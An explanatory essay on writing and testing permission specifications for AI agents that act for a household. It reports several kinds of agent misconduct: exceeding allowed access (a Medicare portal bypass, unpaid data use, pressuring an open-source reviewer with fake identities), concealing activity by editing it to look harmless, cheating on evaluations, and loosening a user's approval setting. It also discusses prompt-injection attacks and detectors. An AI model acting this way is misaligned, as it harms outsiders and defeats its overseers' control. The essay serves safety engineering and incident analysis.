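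Claude had a setting called "Needs approval", but sometimes let a model decide instead, without telling the user. With this setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this at least three times before reporting it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user had chosen to be asked and could not turn off the automatic decisions without blocking the tool or removing its access. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

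Frequent questions also encourage people to click through by habit, as they do with cookie banners. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. Time pressure and trust also affected how closely they examined requests. The researchers conclude that a series of approvals may reflect fatigue and that systems shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

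This is a good argument against letting an agent learn its permissions from past approvals. If Ana has approved ten payments in a row, she may be happy with such payments, or she may have been distracted. The participants all worked with software professionally, and people who don't would probably find the requests harder to judge.

Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach. Suppose Ana refuses a €480 quote from a van firm. She may want a cheaper firm, or may have decided to borrow a car. If the system records only "no", the agent may come back with a quote for €470 even if she no longer wants a van.

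A model can review the actions instead, but it lets some attacks through and blocks some legitimate actions. Ji and colleagues tested IsolateGPT for comparison, a system that separates an agent's tools and uses language models to plan how they work together. It let through fewer than 1% of attacks on AgentDojo. But it wrongly flagged 18% of legitimate tasks that needed two tools, and when attackers hid instructions in a database that its planning model consulted, between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded. A low error rate against one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about another. Shi and colleagues found that three specialised prompt injection detectors had high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms on AgentDojo.

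Even a perfectly attentive user can't consent for anyone else, but in both Progent and SEAgent, "ask" means asking the user. For the €900 deposit, the rule needs to name Ben:

ask(Ben, pay €900 to the landlord, once)

The system then has to send the question to Ben through a channel that Ana and her agent can't use to answer for him. None of this requires new technology, but the operator has to respect answers from people who aren't its customers.

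### What developers tell their models

Developers also write norms in plain language and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec has included a section on the scope of an agent's autonomy since September 2025, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Both distinguish the parties whose instructions the model should act on from everyone else. These parties, which the constitution calls principals, are the model's developer, the operator and the user.

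| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Keep to an agreed scope, which covers permitted sub-goals, acceptable side effects, the use of access, and when to pause | Stay within what the principals have asked for and authorised, as a conscientious professional would |
| Side effects | Consider them, keep unapproved ones small, and tell the user about them | Take special care before destructive actions, when it is most worth pausing to ask |
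| People who aren't principals | Emails, web pages and tool results carry no authority by default; limits on harm and rules on privacy protect outsiders | Treat their instructions as information; don't harm or deceive them for a principal |

The Model Spec is more useful for writing a specification, because its description of scope is close to a list of fields that an operator could fill in. The constitution does more for someone like Dina, because it asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, even though Claude doesn't represent that side's interests. An agent that follows this won't tell her that the sofa has no stains when it does.

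Ben's position is less clear under both documents. He isn't a principal when Ana gives the instructions, but he is more than a bystander because he owns a third of the sofa. A model that follows either text might well pause before selling it. But neither text specifies whose consent is needed to sell a jointly owned sofa, so the list of rights still has to specify it.

### Adding judgement to fixed rules

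A model can judge cases that no rule describes. For example, it can detect that a message accepts an offer even though the tool call is only "send", that a neighbour's hospital stay is private, or that a request for €20 within half an hour looks like a scam. Fixed rules can cover such cases only if someone foresaw them and found a way to express them in arguments or labels.

Relying on a model's judgement makes its actions harder to predict, because nobody can read that judgement in advance the way Ana and Ben can read a list of recipients. Anthropic's constitution generally prefers judgement despite this trade-off, but it favours firm rules where mistakes would be severe or where people would have a reason to manipulate the model. Both conditions apply to payments made with somebody else's money.

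The two can work together if judgement may only make the result stricter. Rank the answers so that "forbid" is stricter than "ask" and "ask" is stricter than "allow", and then take:

final answer = the stricter of (rule's answer, model's answer)

| Proposed call | Rule | Model | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay €60 to the electricity supplier | allow | ask, because the bill asks for payment by tonight and looks forged | ask |
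| Pay the €900 deposit | ask Ben | allow, because the deadline is tonight | ask Ben |
| Send Ben's payslip to the van company | forbid | allow, because it shows Ana's address | forbid |

The electricity payment shows what judgement adds, and the other two examples show why it shouldn't be able to overrule the rules. In the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested, Claude's automatic decisions loosened the user's setting, while ChatGPT's safety checks tightened it, which they consider less risky. But tightening can also block legitimate actions. When they asked ChatGPT to send a harmless email that imitated the wording of a prompt injection, it refused, although the user had written the email herself. When a model's judgement forbids an action that no rule forbids, the system should usually ask whoever has the right to decide.

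## Testing a specification and reading its failures

Ana's agent still has to redirect the post. The postal service's form requires the names of the people moving, and because Ana said "get us ready", the agent enters Ana, Ben and Carla. From the following Monday, Ben's letters go to a flat he doesn't live in.

Several faults could have caused this. Perhaps nobody wrote a rule about post. Perhaps a rule said "redirect our post", and the flatmates disagree about who "our" includes. The rule may have been clear, but no software checked the form against it. Or the agent may have had the rule in its instructions and entered all three names anyway. Ben loses his letters in every case, but a better rule would help only in the first two. Testing can reveal most of these faults before anyone submits a form.

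### Three questions and a test for each

The flatmates can check whether a rule matches what they meant without using an AI model. Ana, Ben and Carla each get the same list of 50 invented actions and write "allow", "forbid" or "ask" beside each one, without seeing the rules or each other's answers. Somebody then applies the rules to the list. If all three flatmates give the same answer but applying the rule gives a different one, the rule is wrong. For example, they might all call an €80 locksmith's bill a household bill, but the list of permitted recipients has no locksmith. If the flatmates disagree with each other, as they might over van hire, they need to settle the matter before anyone can write a correct rule. All three should also contribute actions to the list, since Ana won't think of everything that worries Ben.

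To test whether the system enforces the rule, the tester leaves out the model and sends calls straight to the software that checks them. For the €500 limit, the calls could include payments of €499, €500 and €501, two payments of €450 to the same firm, the same two payments at the same instant, and a payment through a browser instead of the pay tool. Fixed rules give the same answer to the same input, so each case needs only one attempt, and one wrong answer proves a fault.

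Some rules can't be enforced by a simple check, such as a rule that messages to Dina must be honest. To test whether the agent follows such a rule anyway, the tester puts it in the agent's instructions, switches off the checks, and sets tasks that are easier to finish by breaking it. A few tasks should be impossible to finish without breaking it. The model may act differently each time, so the test needs many runs, and it measures how often the agent follows the rule instead of giving a pass or fail. The people and accounts in the test must be simulated. Several incidents in 2026 happened because agents under test could reach real ones.

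### Error rates for each party

An agent's errors don't fall evenly on everyone, so a tester should calculate two rates for each party:

false allow rate = wrongly allowed actions that wrong this party ÷ all tested actions that would wrong this party

false deny rate = wrongly blocked actions that this party should get ÷ all tested actions that this party should get

An action that would wrong two people counts once for each of them. If the system should have asked Ben but instead asked Ana and went ahead, that is a false allow for Ben. False denies can also hurt people other than the user, for example when the agent refuses to repay Ben the €10 that Ana owes him or to tell Carla when the van is coming. Unnecessary questions are best counted separately, unless the delay prevents the action.

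Here are invented results from 1,000 test actions, each of which concerns either Ana or someone else.

| Who the error would hurt | Should be blocked | Wrongly allowed | Should be allowed | Wrongly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 180 | 2 (1.1%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| Anyone else | 20 | 10 (50%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 12 (6%) | 800 | 50 (6.3%) |

The system permits half of the actions that would wrong someone other than Ana, even though it gets 93.8% of all actions right and has an overall false allow rate of only 6%. That rate is low because such actions make up only a tenth of the harmful actions in the test.

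Average accuracy can also improve without helping affected parties. If the operator eliminates all 38 of Ana's false denies, accuracy rises to 97.6%, but Ben is no better off. The operator has good reason to start there, because Ana is the customer and notices when the agent refuses her. Ben might never discover why his letters stopped coming. An operator who relied on complaints would tend to loosen the rules, so the false allow rate for affected parties needs its own target.

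### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent goes through 300 runs without breaking a rule. If it breaks the rule with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, that is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of runs would still pass the test about one time in twenty, so the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate of an agent that passes is about 1%. For n runs without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/n. The last column of the table assumes that the agent takes 200 actions a day of the kind tested.

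| Clean runs | Upper bound on the true rate | Violations this still allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 2 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days |

The bound depends on the number of relevant tests. In the example above, only 20 actions would have wronged someone other than Ana. Even if the system had blocked all 20, its false allow rate for such actions could still be as high as 14%. To bound that rate at 1%, a tester needs about 300 tests of such actions, with every action blocked, however many tests there are for Ana.

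The runs also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty repetitions of ten scenarios give little evidence of how an agent will behave in an eleventh. Agents can also affect each other's runs, as the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, one agent in a cybersecurity test left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

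Some failures are too rare for a test of ordinary size to catch reliably. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. At this rate, a 300-run test would have a 1.3% chance of containing at least one such failure, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

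### Four kinds of failure in the 2026 record

Once something has gone wrong, the first task is to find out which part of the specification failed.

| Kind of failure | How to recognise it | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing rule | No rule covers the action | Write one with the people it affects |
| Ambiguous rule | Reasonable readers disagree about whether it covers the action | Ask the parties what they meant |
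| Unenforced rule | The rule is clear, but no software checks it and the agent breaks it by mistake | Add a check outside the model |
| Known rule ignored | The agent had received the rule, or a refusal, and worked around it | Add a check, and change how developers train the model |

A single incident can involve more than one kind.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July because its instructions were missing a rule. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, one of which was about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal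 data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The tip went to spam, but it could have wasted detectives' time or sent them after an innocent person.

AISI's incident also began with a missing rule. AISI ran a hard cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. The volunteer refused, and AISI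 has found no resulting harm outside the test.

Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI writes that such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary because alignment training is supposed to teach models acceptable behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which seems more like working around a known rule than lacking one. AISI can't yet say, though, when the agent treated its situation as real and when it treated it as a fictional exercise.

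The best example of an ambiguous rule comes from a US state agency's dashboard, which gives every visitor a digital token but is supposed to charge for some of the data. Mythos 5 used a token to get that data without paying. The token made this technically possible, but the fee indicated that it wasn't permitted. Most people would probably have recognised the fee as a rule, but the agency could prevent the confusion by giving the token only to people who have paid.

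Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers the Philadelphia tip, describes two other cases. In one, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction was clear, but nothing enforced it. Ana's agent, which is supposed to fill in web pages and leave the last button to a person, could make the same mistake. The software has to block every button that might submit something, because the agent may not know which one is last.

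In the other case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. It isn't clear from Search Engine Journal's account whether the model had been told to use only the copy, so the rule may have been missing or unenforced. In either case, a test environment without access to the real site would have prevented the submission.

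In June, OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. As BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes, an agent asked a Medicare statistics portal for information, and the portal denied it access. The agent then got past the restriction and opened files that weren't public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The agent ignored a known rule, since the portal had explicitly refused it access, but the portal also failed to enforce its restriction.

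Most of the cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* are probably of the same kind, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes only cases where an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each of the 44 cases on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and what it did to conceal this. Twenty-five involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

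The catalogue can't show how often agents overstep. Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, and 21 of the 24 from public sources come from Anthropic's reports on its models, possibly because Anthropic publishes more. METR also warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about worse incidents. It compares each action only with what the user wanted, so the catalogue would leave out a case where an agent wronged Ben at Ana's request.

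### How often agents overstep

Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of AISI's runs, about 1,900 times the rate of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its records, but the two figures measure different things. AISI set a very hard task with open internet access and counted many kinds of action, while Anthropic looked for break-ins among a large and varied set of past runs. In AISI's test, the rate was about 21% for Mythos 5 (9 of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 of 35). The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs between them, which is too few to show that they are safe. If those runs were independent and the five models had the same underlying rate, that rate could still be almost 7%.

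Scores on ordinary work also depend on the design of the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's tests of destructive actions for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. In one test, the final version failed 0.8% of the time, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25% of the time. In another, run in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, testers prefilled the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview then behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. The prefilled test measures how a model continues a response that someone else began, so it doesn't show how often the model would begin that way itself. It may still be useful for evaluating an agent that takes over a half-finished task from another agent.

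METR also found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating in its capability evaluations, which measure what models can do and aren't designed to provoke misbehaviour. This count doesn't give a rate without the total number of attempts.

Monitoring real work gives much lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures exclude any cases the monitoring missed. The first figure means less than one circumvention every 50 days for an agent that produces 200 responses a day, but it could mean up to 1,000 a day for a service that produces ten million.

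Agents may overstep rarely even though surveys suggest that the problem is widespread among companies. In one vendor-commissioned survey, 65% of firms said they had seen agents act outside their scope. The vendor sells protection against such actions, so it benefits from a high number, and the answers depend on what each firm counts as out of scope. But even if the figure is right, a low rate of violations could explain it. If a firm's agents take 200 actions on each of 250 working days, they take 50,000 actions a year. If every firm is like this, a rate of about one violation per 48,000 actions is enough for 65% of them to see at least one within a year.

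A developer benefits from reporting few or minor failures, so Anthropic's judgement that its latest cases had minimal impact deserves some scepticism. Its admission that the cases happened is more convincing because it makes the company look worse. AISI's report is especially credible for the same reason, since it describes a failure in AISI's own tests and attributes it partly to AISI's choices.

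Ana's operator can't use any of these figures as her agent's error rate, so the operator has to test the agent with her rules and the tools it will use.

### After a failure

When someone discovers that the post has been redirected, the operator should first stop the agent from submitting more forms and save its logs, then tell the people affected.

Ana, Ben and Carla all need to know, and so does the postal service, which received a form that two of the three people on it had never approved. A useful message explains what the agent did and on what date, which letters may have gone to the wrong flat, and how to get them back.

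Companies have been slow to send such messages. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip 72 days after its model sent it and notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). OpenAI knew about the Australian incident in August but told the government only on 10 September, by emailing a general inbox. Anthropic also found three break-ins in its records, the earliest from April, and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

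Users often notice problems much sooner. The AI Incident Database lists a report by a user named Shumer, who stopped an agent while it was deleting files from his computer. People outside the task can't watch the agent work, so operators must search their logs for harm to them instead of waiting for complaints. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration said in October 2026 that it now requires AI companies to notify affected parties. The specification should also name a contact for each party and set a deadline for notifying them, perhaps 24 hours after discovery for a redirected letter.

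The next step is to undo what can be undone. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project, to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the people they had contacted. Ana can cancel the redirection and return the letters, but nobody can restore Ben's privacy if her agent has already opened and scanned Ben's letters.

Compensation covers some of the remaining harm. If Ben missed a reminder and paid a €25 late fee, the specification's list of outstanding duties should include repaying him. Ana and the operator may disagree about who should pay, but Ben shouldn't have to wait for them to settle it. One of them should pay him now and recover the money from the other later.

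How to revise the specification depends on the kind of failure. The word "us" caused the failure with the post, so Ana can clarify that she meant only herself. If the agent had instead ignored a clear rule, the operator would need to add a check that holds the form back. Anthropic made a similar change to its cybersecurity tests. Under the practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the tests should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify the configuration before each evaluation.

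The operator also shouldn't be the only one to judge what went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models involved and their training data. An investigation like that would be excessive for a few letters, but the operator could at least give Ben the part of the log that concerns him.

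Finally, the operator has to retest the revised rules, including on actions they should allow. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic's new safeguards blocked every case in its October report. This test is necessary, but disconnecting the agent from the internet would also pass it, because it only checks whether actions are blocked.

Suppose the operator tests three rules on 60 invented forms. Twelve of the forms would change something for Ben or Carla without their consent, and the other 48 are harmless.

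| Rule for forms | Wrongly allowed, of 12 | Wrongly held up, of 48 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow any form for the move | 12 | 0 |
| Ask everyone the form names | 0 | 14 |
| Ask everyone whose post, money or registration the form would change | 0 | 3 |

The second rule stops every harmful form, but it also delays Ana's application for a parking permit for the van, because the form lists all the residents of the flat even though it changes nothing for them. If Carla is on holiday and doesn't answer before the deadline, Ana loses the permit. The third rule avoids most of these delays, but it relies on a model to judge what a form would change. Although it allowed none of the twelve harmful forms in the test, its actual false allow rate could be as high as 22%, so the operator needs to test many more harmful forms before trusting the rule.
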